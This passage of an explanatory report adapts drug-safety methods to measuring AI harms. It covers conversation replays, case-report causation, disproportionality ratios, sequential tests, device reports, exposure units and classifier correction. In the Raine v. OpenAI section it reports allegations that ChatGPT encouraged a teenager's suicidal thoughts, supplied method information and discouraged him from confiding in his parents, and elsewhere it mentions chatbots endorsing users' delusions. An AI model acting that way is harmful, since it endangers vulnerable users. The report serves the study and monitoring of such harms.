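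Of the drug-safety tests for causation, stopping and restarting exposure work least well for harms from AI. Closing the app won't undo a disastrous message or restore lost savings, and a person who does improve after quitting may have quit because they were already improving. Deliberately re-exposing someone to a chatbot that seems to have fed their delusions would be unethical. Naranjo's scale gives the points for restarting without an actual restart if doctors already know the link well and repeating the exposure would be unsafe, but few harms from AI are that well established.

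A drug has a known composition, but two people who ask a chatbot the same question on the same day may be using systems that behave differently. The reviewer therefore needs the operator's record of the complete conversation, the exact model version, the system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions to the model), any memories saved from earlier chats, and the user's settings, files and connected tools. A screenshot is a weak substitute because it leaves out the earlier messages and is easy to edit.

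Public reports rarely contain these details. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) notes that reports of crashes involving the same model of driverless car often lack the technical details needed to tell one failure from another. The timing can also be uncertain. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of fraud, it remains unclear exactly when the faulty components came into use.

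A reviewer can send an AI system the same input again, which is an advantage over medicine, where no patient can take the same first dose twice.

### Replaying the conversation

A replay is a kind of rechallenge, but it tests only the system. It can show that a chatbot tends to give dangerous advice and can't show that the advice hurt anyone. A sound replay test has several steps:

1. Restore the version, system prompt, memories, settings and earlier messages from the original conversation.
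2. Write down what will count as a failure before seeing any new answers.
3. Run the conversation many times in separate sessions, with the same degree of randomness that users get.
4. Have someone grade the answers without knowing which setup produced them.
5. Change one thing at a time, such as the saved memories or the model version, and see whether the failure rate moves.

If a credit model always gives the same output for the same input, a reviewer can confirm a decision with one replay, then change a single detail of the application to see whether it affected the decision. Chatbot responses are usually partly random, so the reviewer needs many runs to check a report about one.

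A single failure in a faithful replay proves that the system can fail in that way, but not that it often does. One failure in 300 replays gives an estimated rate of about 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.01% to 1.8%. The reported conversation shouldn't count as one of the 300, because its failure prompted the test.

If none of the replays fails, the reviewer can still calculate how high the rate might be. When each replay has a probability *p* of failing and the replays are independent,

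> chance of seeing no failure in *n* replays = (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A true rate much above 1% would probably have produced at least one failure, so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. A general shortcut, the rule of three, puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ *n*.

| Replays, none of which failed | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
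| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% (the shortcut gives 30%) |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A reviewer who tries a prompt ten times and can't reproduce the complaint has ruled out very little, because ten tries would usually miss a failure that occurs 1% of the time. A 1% rate isn't negligible. If 50,000 people send much the same request, about 500 of them will get the bad answer. In a conversation with 200 replies, each with an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one bad reply is 87%.

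The limit applies only to the conversation the reviewer replayed, and only if the runs are independent. If the reviewer turns off the randomness, 300 nearly identical answers may amount to a single test.

#### Why a clean replay can miss the fault

A chatbot's answer depends on its whole context, including earlier messages and saved memories. Suppose a model endorses a delusion in 20% of its replies when its memory already contains the user's false belief, but never otherwise. If such a user complains and a reviewer pastes their last question into a new account 300 times, the reviewer will see no failures and put the rate below 1%. That estimate is correct for new accounts, but the rate for the user who complained is at least 20 times higher.

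In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. A reviewer with the full log can restore the conversation up to the disputed reply and regenerate only that reply several hundred times. This shows how the model behaves at that point but not how often conversations reach it, since a different answer early on might have led the user to write something else. If the operator has deleted the saved memories or retired the model version, a failed replay shows only that the remaining setup didn't produce the fault, and the reviewer should record the answer as unknown.

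### Whether one report can ever be enough

Doctors usually treat a published case as a reason to look further. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some cases need no further proof of cause. They describe four types:

- The drug itself forms the damage, as in a kidney stone made mostly of the drug triamterene.
- The injury has a location or pattern that points to the drug, such as mouth ulcers from aspirin applied there.
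- A physical or chemical test on the patient demonstrates the effect, as when skin reacts to the drug and ultraviolet light together but not to suitable controls.
- An infection matches the organism in a contaminated product.

None of these depends on timing or on a restart, but the evidence has to be specific. If a stone contains only a little triamterene, the drug may have settled on a stone that was already forming, which would make the drug what Aronson and Hauben call an innocent bystander. They also accept that a definitive case does not show how large the risk is.

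An AI system can leave equally direct evidence when its output is itself the harm, or when it acts without a person in between. If a chatbot shows one customer another customer's bank details, the log proves the breach. Video and sensor records can do the same for a driverless taxi that hits a parked car. When a harm passes through someone's beliefs or decisions, a damning transcript is more like the trace of triamterene, because it shows that the chatbot was present but not how much it contributed.

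Follow-up studies give reasons for caution about ordinary case reports. Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, traced 63 suspected reactions that five medical journals had published in 1997. About six years later, researchers had not evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported only three. Most of the 63 were therefore untested rather than disproved. Statistical warnings drawn from large report databases have not been confirmed more often. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked for studies confirming 56 of them and found none.

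An older study, Venning's *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions* (1982), followed its cases for longer and reached a more favourable result. Venning judged 35 of 47 anecdotal first reports from 1963 to be clearly correct. However, he accepted 28 of those mainly because the reports were convincing in themselves. Some described an immediate reaction or damage at the site of the injection, and in others the reaction returned on a second exposure or followed from the drug's known effects. Counting those 28 as successes assumes that a case report can prove cause, which a sceptic would dispute. The other 19 reports are a better test, and researchers had verified seven of them after 18 years.

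The two positions are closer than they look, and Aronson co-authored both 2006 papers. Only a few reports settle the question of cause. The practical lesson for an operator is to sort reports by the quality of their evidence before counting them, then test the serious ones that remain uncertain. Waiting for someone else to test them can take years. One of Venning's seven, the link between oral contraceptives and heart attacks, took seven years to be verified by a study and 13 to gain general acceptance.

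### A chatbot case in court

Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists claims of wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company responsible for a defective product without proof that it was careless. According to the article, the Raines say OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

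OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke OpenAI's terms of use. It also said that the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

No court has decided between these accounts. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among the ChatGPT cases it considered handling together. *Case Update*, by the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the family, reports that the cases now proceed jointly in San Francisco. In August 2026 the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The families' cases were still open on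 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

Nobody disputes that Adam died. A complete log would largely settle what ChatGPT wrote to him, since it would show every reply, its time and its context. The two sides' claims about the log may both be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give a dangerous answer on another occasion, and the safe replies don't cancel the dangerous one.

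Cause is much harder to establish. The chats came before the death, so the timing is compatible with the Raines' account. Because the harm was a death, a reviewer can't check whether it stops when use stops and returns when use resumes. The sides disagree most about other causes. If Adam did have suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, they might have led to his death without it, or they might have made him more vulnerable to what it wrote. Naranjo's instructions would count only the first as an alternative cause, because the second makes his earlier thoughts a risk factor. On the public record, the best fit among the WHO-UMC categories is "possible", which means the chatbot could have contributed but something else could also explain the death. A court will apply its own standard of proof to much fuller evidence.

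The logs could show whether his messages became more desperate after particular replies, whether he said he was acting on something ChatGPT had written, and whether he mentioned plans to confide in someone and then dropped them. They can't show what he would have done without the chatbot, or what he said and heard away from it. The same limit applies to another family's evidence. Charbel Habib told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his 15-year-old son's sessions with ChatGPT before the boy died. Anyone with the transcripts can check that count, but it doesn't measure how the words affected him.

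A reviewer could investigate whether other users face the same danger without resolving what caused Adam's death. With his full history and the original model, the reviewer could replay the disputed exchanges and measure how often ChatGPT gives a dangerous reply at those points. If it does so repeatedly, OpenAI has a fault to fix, even if a jury finds that the fault didn't cause his death. OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of crisis can't establish what happened to a particular user. Similar allegations from other families in the coordinated lawsuits may point to a shared fault. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment* explains that the centre typically needs more than one case report to identify a safety signal.

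## Finding patterns across many reports

A signal is a pattern in reports that is strong enough to justify investigation but doesn't yet prove cause. Such patterns are hard to find when a safety team can count reports but doesn't know how many people used the product. VAERS and the FDA's databases of drug and device reports have this weakness. They rely on passive surveillance, in which officials wait for people to send reports. In active surveillance, officials look for harm in a defined population with known exposure, such as the members of one health insurer, so they can calculate a rate. This costs more, and somebody must first decide which harm to look for. In medicine, passive surveillance mostly raises suspicions, which active surveillance then tests.

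### Comparing shares of reports

When drug safety specialists lack exposure figures, they compare what the reports are about. Their standard method, disproportionality analysis, compares the share of one product's reports that describe a given harm with the share for other products. Suppose an operator has 10,000 reports about a chatbot, 1,000 of them about version A, and staff have identified those that describe medication errors, such as a wrong dose.

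| | Medication errors | Other complaints | All reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version A | 40 (a) | 960 (b) | 1,000 |
| Other versions | 90 (c) | 8,910 (d) | 9,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

> PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 4% ÷ 1% = 4.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds, which compare medication errors with all other complaints:

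> ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (40 × 8,910) ÷ (960 × 90) = 4.1

The two are close whenever the harm makes up a small share of all reports. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a study of two cancer drugs, gives the usual way to calculate the margin of error for the ROR:

> standard error of ln(ROR) = √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

For version A, the standard error is 0.193 and the natural logarithm of the ROR is 1.417. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, then exponentiating, gives a 95% interval of about 2.8 to 6.0 for the ROR.

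The cancer study counted a reaction as a signal if it had at least three reports and the lower end of the interval was above 1. *Potential protective role of GLP-1 receptor agonists for lithium-induced nephrotoxicity* uses the Evans criteria, which require more than two reports, an ROR above 2 and a chi-squared value above 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table is from what we'd expect if every version had the same mix of complaints. It is about 63 for our table, so version A's medication errors easily meet both sets of criteria.

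Comparing shares has an advantage over comparing counts. If version A's use doubles, or its users become twice as likely to report problems of every kind, its 40 medication reports become 80 and its 1,000 total reports become 2,000, but the PRR stays at 4.0.

But a PRR of 4.0 doesn't mean that version A makes four times as many medication errors per conversation. Suppose version A had 1 million conversations and the other versions had 9 million. Version A would then have 40 medication reports per million conversations and the others 10, so the reported rates would also differ fourfold. If version A had instead had 4 million conversations, both rates would be 10 per million, but the PRR would still be 4.0 because version A's users reported other problems less often.

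### When other complaints hide a signal

Suppose an adjustment makes version A curt, and 3,000 more users write in to complain about its tone. The 40 medication reports now make up 1% of 4,000 reports, the same share as for the other versions, so both ratios fall to 1. An automatic alarm based on the ratio would switch off, even though the number of medication errors hasn't fallen.

Drug safety specialists call this masking, and it also works in reverse. If the operator fixed a formatting bug that caused 500 of version A's original complaints, the same 40 reports would make up 8% of the remaining 500, and the PRR would double to 8.0.

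Masking is probably a bigger risk for chatbots than for drugs, because a feedback button collects complaints about style along with reports of danger. The analyst can remove large categories unrelated to safety and recalculate the ratio. It also helps to track the raw number of medication reports, which never changed in this example.

### Small counts and chance

Ratios based on a handful of reports swing wildly. If an analyst expects 0.05 reports of some rare harm and one arrives, the observed number is 20 times the expected number. Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling ratios based on little data towards 1, the value for no difference. *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* gives a common version:

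> expected reports = reports on the product × reports of the harm ÷ all reports
>
> shrunken ratio = (observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)

Adding half a report to both the observed and expected numbers barely changes their ratio when it is based on hundreds of reports, but greatly reduces it when it is based on one. *Assessment of pancreatitis associated with tocilizumab use* explains that the correction is used because an observed or expected number close to zero can give misleading results. In each row of this table, the observed number is 20 times the expected number.

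| Observed | Expected | Shrunken ratio | Lower end of 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 13.7 | 8.1 |
| 200 | 10 | 19.1 | 16.2 |

The lower ends come from a standard approximation, which works on the base-2 logarithm of the shrunken ratio:

> lower end of the logarithm = log₂(ratio) − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^−0.5 − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^−1.5

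A single report can't meet the usual standard for a statistical signal, because the lower end of its uncertainty interval is far below 1, but three reports are just enough to meet it.

In the medication example, the expected number is 1,000 × 130 ÷ 10,000, or 13, and the shrunken ratio is 40.5 ÷ 13.5, or 3.0. This is lower than the PRR mostly because the total used to calculate the expected number includes version A's own reports.

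Shrinkage doesn't remove every false signal. An operator that checks 50 kinds of harm in each of 20 versions has 1,000 tables. Even if no version were worse than the others, about 2.5% of the intervals would lie entirely above 1, giving about 25 false signals. Staff have to read the reports behind each signal, and should remove duplicates first.

### Publicity and time since launch

Publicity distorts the ratio when it affects one product and one harm more than others. Suppose a newspaper describes a medication error by version A, and its users become twice as likely to report such errors. Version A now has 80 medication error reports out of 1,040, and the PRR rises from 4.0 to 7.7 even though the system hasn't changed. Drug researchers call this notoriety bias. Analysts can check for it by recalculating the ratio using only harms that people reported before the story appeared.

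Reports also tend to spike soon after a product goes on sale, a pattern known as the Weber effect. If new users complain about different things from experienced ones, a version in its first month will have an unusual mix of reports whatever its quality. Comparing the first 30 days of each version is fairer than comparing a new version with the whole history of an old one. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* had this problem with devices that treat abnormal heart rhythms. One catheter had a raised share of strokes among its 403 reports, but it had been on the market only briefly, and the FDA's database doesn't record how many procedures doctors performed with each device.

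*Potential protective role of GLP-1 receptor agonists for lithium-induced nephrotoxicity* suggests that shrinkage helps with both problems. That seems doubtful unless the counts are small. Shrinkage protects against random variation, but it barely corrects for a large surge in reports. If a news story brings in 200 reports where the analyst expected 10, the shrunken ratio is 19.1, close to the raw ratio of 20.

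### Testing for a harmed group as reports arrive

An operator may also need to know whether one group of users is harmed more than others. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai and colleagues propose comparing each group's share of reports with its share of users. If women over 65 make up 10% of users but send 25% of reports, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5. The operator chooses a threshold, such as 2, and flags any group for which there is strong evidence that this factor exceeds it.

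Patterns are hard to detect reliably because reports arrive one at a time and the operator wants to spot them as soon as possible. The stated false-alarm rate of an ordinary statistical test applies to a single run. Rerunning the test after every new report, or running it for dozens of groups, makes at least one false alarm more likely.

One of the paper's solutions works like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the next report will come from a particular group. The group makes up 10% of users and the threshold is 2, so the gambler should profit only if it sends more than 20% of reports. With one choice of stake, a report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends exactly 20% of reports, the average multiplier is

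> 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1

and the gambler can't expect to gain. If the group sends half of all reports, each typical pair multiplies the money by 1.4 × 0.9, or 1.26, and the dollar grows to about $290 after 49 reports.

A gambler in a fair or losing game has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning $1 into $290, no matter how long the game lasts or how often anyone checks. With 29 groups and a separate gambler for each, the chance that any of them reaches $290 by luck alone is at most 29 ÷ 290, or 10%. The $290 threshold therefore corrects for both the repeated looks and the number of groups. The real test also adjusts the stakes as reports come in, so that it can detect an over-represented group sooner.

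#### From over-representation to risk

A group may send more than its share of reports because its members suffer more harm or because they report more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues put a limit on how much reporting could differ. Suppose that no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm. Then

> relative risk ≥ over-representation ÷ largest plausible difference in reporting

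If the test shows that a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, the group's relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, which means its members suffer the harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

The result depends on the limit of 1.25, which nobody can work out from the reports alone. If the true limit were 1.75, the same result would be compatible with no extra harm. Differences in reporting that large are quite possible, since New Yorkers in some areas report similar street problems three times as fast as people in others. An operator can use a survey or a list of known victims to choose a realistic limit.

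The test can also miss a group that is harmed more than average. Suppose a group suffers harm at 1.4 times the average rate but sends half as many reports per harm. Its share of reports will be 0.7 times its share of users, so the test won't flag it, however many reports come in.

A faster alarm isn't necessarily a better one. Dai and colleagues simulated complaints across 115 groups using real US mortgage applications from 2019, where the harm was refusing someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. With a threshold of 1.8, the betting test took 16,425 reports on average to raise an alarm when financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, and 4,629 when they were the least likely. The complaints in the second case were less reliable, and the groups flagged had a lower true relative risk, averaging 1.76 compared with 1.98.

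### Myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination

In the same paper, Dai and colleagues tried the test on a harm that researchers later confirmed. They ran the VAERS reports that mentioned both a Covid-19 vaccine and myocarditis through the test in the order they arrived. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups and allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm. To estimate each group's share of vaccinated people, they multiplied figures for age by figures for sex, which assumes that men and women of the same age had similar uptake.

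The table gives the date in 2021 when each test flagged men aged 18 to 29 and the number of reports that had arrived by then. The two counting tests track the group's share of reports without the bets. The guarantee against false alarms is exact for one of them and approximate for the other.

| Threshold | Approximate counting test | Betting test | Exact counting test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0 | 34 (22 February) | 61 (23 March) | 69 (28 March) |
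| 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 69 (28 March) | 74 (31 March) |
| 3.0 | 70 (30 March) | 80 (5 April) | 111 (20 April) |

At a threshold of 2, the tests flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, after 241 to 530 reports. They could hardly have done so earlier, because vaccination of children aged 12 to 15 had only just begun.

These impressive figures may reflect a lucky ordering of the reports. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the exact counting test flagged a group by the hundredth report in only about 20 of the shuffles, the betting test in about 80, and the approximate test in all 100.

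More importantly, the test counts reports of one harm that the analyst has already chosen, so an alarm on 22 February would have required someone to be watching for myocarditis by then. Dai and colleagues suggest that doctors' published case studies could have given the analyst the idea to look for it. An operator could test for hundreds of harms at once, but it would have to raise the threshold for an alarm to account for the number of tests, and it would still miss any harm that nobody had thought to include.

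Confirming the risk required data with known exposure. The paper cites two later studies, by Witberg and colleagues in 2021 and Oster and colleagues in 2022, that identified young men as the group most affected. Oster's team compared VAERS reports with the number of doses given and with the number of cases expected without vaccination, at most about 2 per million doses. This gave them a denominator, but the cases still came from reports. Witberg's team searched the medical records of a large Israeli health organisation, which recorded which of its members had received the vaccine. These records included patients whose cases nobody had reported, so a readiness to report among young men could not explain the result. Doctors who had heard the news might still have tested young men more often.

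Regulators don't always wait for this kind of confirmation, as the US pause of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine in April 2021 shows.

### What device reports reveal about medical AI

Reporting on AI medical devices is the closest existing parallel to drug reporting. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The reports go into MAUDE, a public database where each device has a product code.

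In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports. One identifies bacteria and other microbes in patient samples, and the other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues decline to conclude that these products are worse than the rest, because nobody knows how often people used each device and the two manufacturers may just have been more diligent about reporting.

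The records also lacked basic details. None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 73% didn't record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Only two reports were in the death category, and neither account gave a reason to blame the device. By contrast, a system for monitoring hospital patients' heart rates had just two reports, both of failures to send emergency alerts to the right people. An analyst who ranked devices by number of reports, or even by number of deaths, would have focused on the wrong device.

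Some harms never reach the database. Kenner (2026) reports in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* that researchers found incomplete, inaccurate and late information from companies had led to an undercount of at least 12,000 events across devices of all kinds.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what an absence of reports means. The researchers searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing for 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826 devices (2.7%), compared with 21 of the 77 that did appear (27%). Devices with a public record of problems were therefore about ten times as likely to have been recalled, but just over half of the 43 recalled devices had no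 such record. The tenfold difference probably overstates how well reports predict recalls, because European safety notices often announce a correction that is already under way.

### Clinicians' reports about AI note-taking

Hospitals increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and write the clinical note. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the comments that clinicians at a large US hospital system typed into one such product between June 2024 and October 2025. Unlike most collections of reports, this one came with figures for how widely the product was used: 50,123 appointments and 470 physicians.

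Only 55 of the physicians left comments, 467 in total. The researchers used software to group comments with similar meanings. On the first pass, it left 148 comments ungrouped, many of them clearly about safety. The researchers then removed 77 comments unrelated to safety, such as general praise, and ran the software again on the remaining 390. The groups became clearer, just as a disproportionality table does when an analyst removes complaints about tone.

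Medication errors formed the largest group, with 72 comments, or 18.5%. They included misspelt drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for reducing a dose gradually. The second-largest group, with 67 comments, concerned sleep medicine, and most of those comments appear to have come from one specialist who left a lot of feedback. A hospital that treated these counts as a ranking of risks might therefore have overestimated the scribe's problems with sleep medicine.

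As a check, the researchers kept at most ten comments from each physician and regrouped them. Medication errors made up 21 of the remaining 101 comments (21%), so the problem didn't depend on one or two prolific users. Comments about sleep medicine fell to 13% but still formed a separate group. Any operator would do well to count how many different people report a problem, as well as how many reports there are.

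Dividing 72 by 50,123 gives 0.14%, but this isn't the scribe's medication error rate. As Dai and colleagues note, a physician may correct a mistake in the note without telling anyone, and 415 of the 470 reported nothing. But the comments did give the hospital a specific fault to look for. It could now take a random sample of notes and compare the medication instructions with recordings of the appointments.

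### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Unlike a drug, an AI product can change every few weeks. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates. Pooling reports across versions can hide a new fault, but separating them leaves few reports for each version. Suppose version A's 1,000 reports came from ten successive releases, each with 100 reports and four medication errors. Each release alone would have a shrunken ratio of 2.5 with a lower end of 0.7, which is not a signal, but together they would have a ratio of 3.0 with a lower end of 2.1, which is a signal. An analyst needs to examine the reports both ways and to know which releases share the suspected component.

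A rise in reports after a product update can also be hard to interpret. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, looked at TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in roughly three years before the maker added AI in 2021, and at least 100 from then until November 2025, or about nine times as many per year. Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved the system misinforming surgeons about where their instruments were. But without the number of operations, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from wider use, and the manufacturer says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. The pattern justifies investigating the instrument-tracking feature, but it can't establish that the AI caused the injuries.

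Drugs also have a fairly narrow range of uses. People ask chatbots about almost anything, so two versions may attract different complaints because they have different users. If hospitals had bought only version A, it would receive more questions about medication and more reports of medication errors. The analyst can partly correct for this by comparing only reports that arose from similar requests.

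Drug safety databases assign each reaction a term from a standard medical dictionary, but for AI there is often no agreement on what counts as an event. At least 16 reports to the FDA claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed rhythm, and it attributed some of the others to how the data were displayed. An analyst would count either 16 events or one, depending on the definition used.

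It can be hard to establish which general-purpose chatbot a report concerns, because chatbots have no product code and the same model may run inside dozens of apps under other names. Users rarely know which version answered them. The operator can look this up in its logs, but Dai and colleagues note that an outside body, such as a regulator or charity, would have almost no information beyond the reports. A form that automatically attached the version and the time would solve much of the problem. Product codes don't solve the whole problem, though. Reuters counted 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, and only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

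Some faults in AI can't appear in individual reports. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. A healthy patient has no grounds for complaint, because the device's prediction included a 20% chance of not having the disease. The error becomes visible only when someone compares all 100 predictions with the outcomes.

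Finding faults like that requires active surveillance, which medical AI largely lacks. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, plans to work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, as Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reported in November. ECRI is still looking for hospitals to help develop the method.

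## Measuring how often the harm occurs

To turn a count of harmful events into a rate, evaluators must decide what counts as one event and what counts as one opportunity for it. These choices alone can change the rate tenfold.

### Choosing the unit of exposure

Suppose a million people use a chatbot in one week. They have 10 million conversations containing 100 million replies, of which 10,000 are dangerous. The dangerous replies occur in 5,000 conversations with 4,000 people.

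| Unit | Exposure in the week | Number affected | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply | 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| Conversation | 10 million | 5,000 | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
| User | 1 million | 4,000 | 0.4% (1 in 250) |

The harm looks 40 times as common per user as per reply, although every row describes the same week. An operator will be tempted to quote the top row and a critic the bottom one, and both will be correct. One line connects them:

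> share of users affected = share of replies that are harmful × replies per user ÷ harmful replies per affected user

With an average of 100 replies per user and 2.5 dangerous replies per affected user, the share of users affected is 0.01% × 100 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4%. Dividing by 2.5 matters because harm is often concentrated among a few users. If all 10,000 dangerous replies went to 100 people in long delusional conversations, the rate per reply would still be 0.01%, but only 0.01% of users would be affected, each receiving an average of 100 dangerous replies.

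A rate per user must also state the period it covers. A weekly rate of 0.4% could still be 0.4% over a year if the same 4,000 people were affected every week, or about 19% if each week's 4,000 were drawn at random from the same million users.

The best denominator for a harm rate depends on how the harm happens. A wrong drug dose can cause harm in one conversation, so it makes sense to measure the rate per conversation. Emotional dependence develops over weeks, so a rate per user makes more sense. Hours suit harms that grow with use, but average hours can mislead. In October 2026, OpenAI said that teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that under 2% used it for more than three hours straight (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). If a harm arises mostly in very long sessions, dividing the number of cases by all teenage users will make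 the risk to that small group look negligible.

For decisions, the denominator should include only cases where the harm was possible. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, 6,000 of them qualify, and the lender wrongly refuses 300 of those who qualify. Wrongful refusals are 3% of all decisions, but a qualified applicant's risk is 5%, because the other 4,000 applicants could not be wrongly refused.

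For hospitals, Santoro suggests counting either each decision where a clinician responds to an AI recommendation or each patient encounter in which AI is active. Encounters are easier to count, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that led to the diagnosis. In hiring, an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many individual decisions the software influences.

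Driving has the most convenient unit of use, the mile, so companies such as Waymo can publish crash rates. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used a proxy based on the "stars" that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub, with each star losing half its weight every two years. After adjusting for this proxy and for media attention, they found that deepfake incidents moved to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months. A proxy like this can help show whether incidents are growing faster than interest in the tools, but not what share of deepfakes do harm. People can also star a tool without running it.

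### Reading a random sample

The most direct way to estimate how often a harm occurs is to draw conversations at random from the logs and have people read them. Unlike complaints, the sample doesn't depend on who noticed a problem or chose to report it.

Measuring a rare harm requires a large sample. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful, a sample of 1,000 will contain one on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of 10,000 should contain about ten, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. Narrowing that to between 0.08% and 0.12% takes about 100,000 conversations. One reader spending five minutes on each would need more than four working years.

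Still, an operator needs far fewer readers to estimate a rate than to catch every case. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of ChatGPT messages. That is a serious problem for the people in those chats, but OpenAI can still get a decent estimate if somebody also reads a random sample.

The sampling unit should match the unit of the rate. A random sample of conversations overrepresents heavy users, so to estimate a rate per user, an operator should sample users at random and read all of their conversations from the week being studied. Reading only one conversation per user would miss most users who had one bad conversation and twenty good ones.

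Even a perfect audit covers only what the logs contain. A reader can see that the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose but usually can't see whether anyone took it. The audit measures dangerous replies, which may be many times more common than injuries. It also misses deleted conversations and harms to people who never used the system, such as the target of a harassing message that the chatbot drafted.

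### Correcting an automated classifier

Because reading conversations is slow, operators use classifiers, programs that sort conversations into harmful and harmless. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag.

If 0.1% of 100,000 conversations are harmful, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity will flag 90 of the 100 harmful conversations and about 200 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 31% of those 290 flagged conversations are harmful. An operator that published the flagged share, 0.29%, as the harm rate would report nearly three times the true rate, even though the classifier is right about 99.8% of harmless conversations.

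If the operator knows both error rates, it can work backwards:

> true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, the corrected rate is (0.0029 + 0.998 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.998 − 1), or 0.1%. But even a small mistake about specificity changes the result a lot. In this table, the classifier's performance stays the same and only the operator's belief about it varies.

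| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% (right) | 99.8% (right) | 0.10% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 99.7% | −0.01% |

An error of ten percentage points in sensitivity barely changes the estimated rate of harm, but an error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity either doubles the estimate or gives an impossible negative rate.

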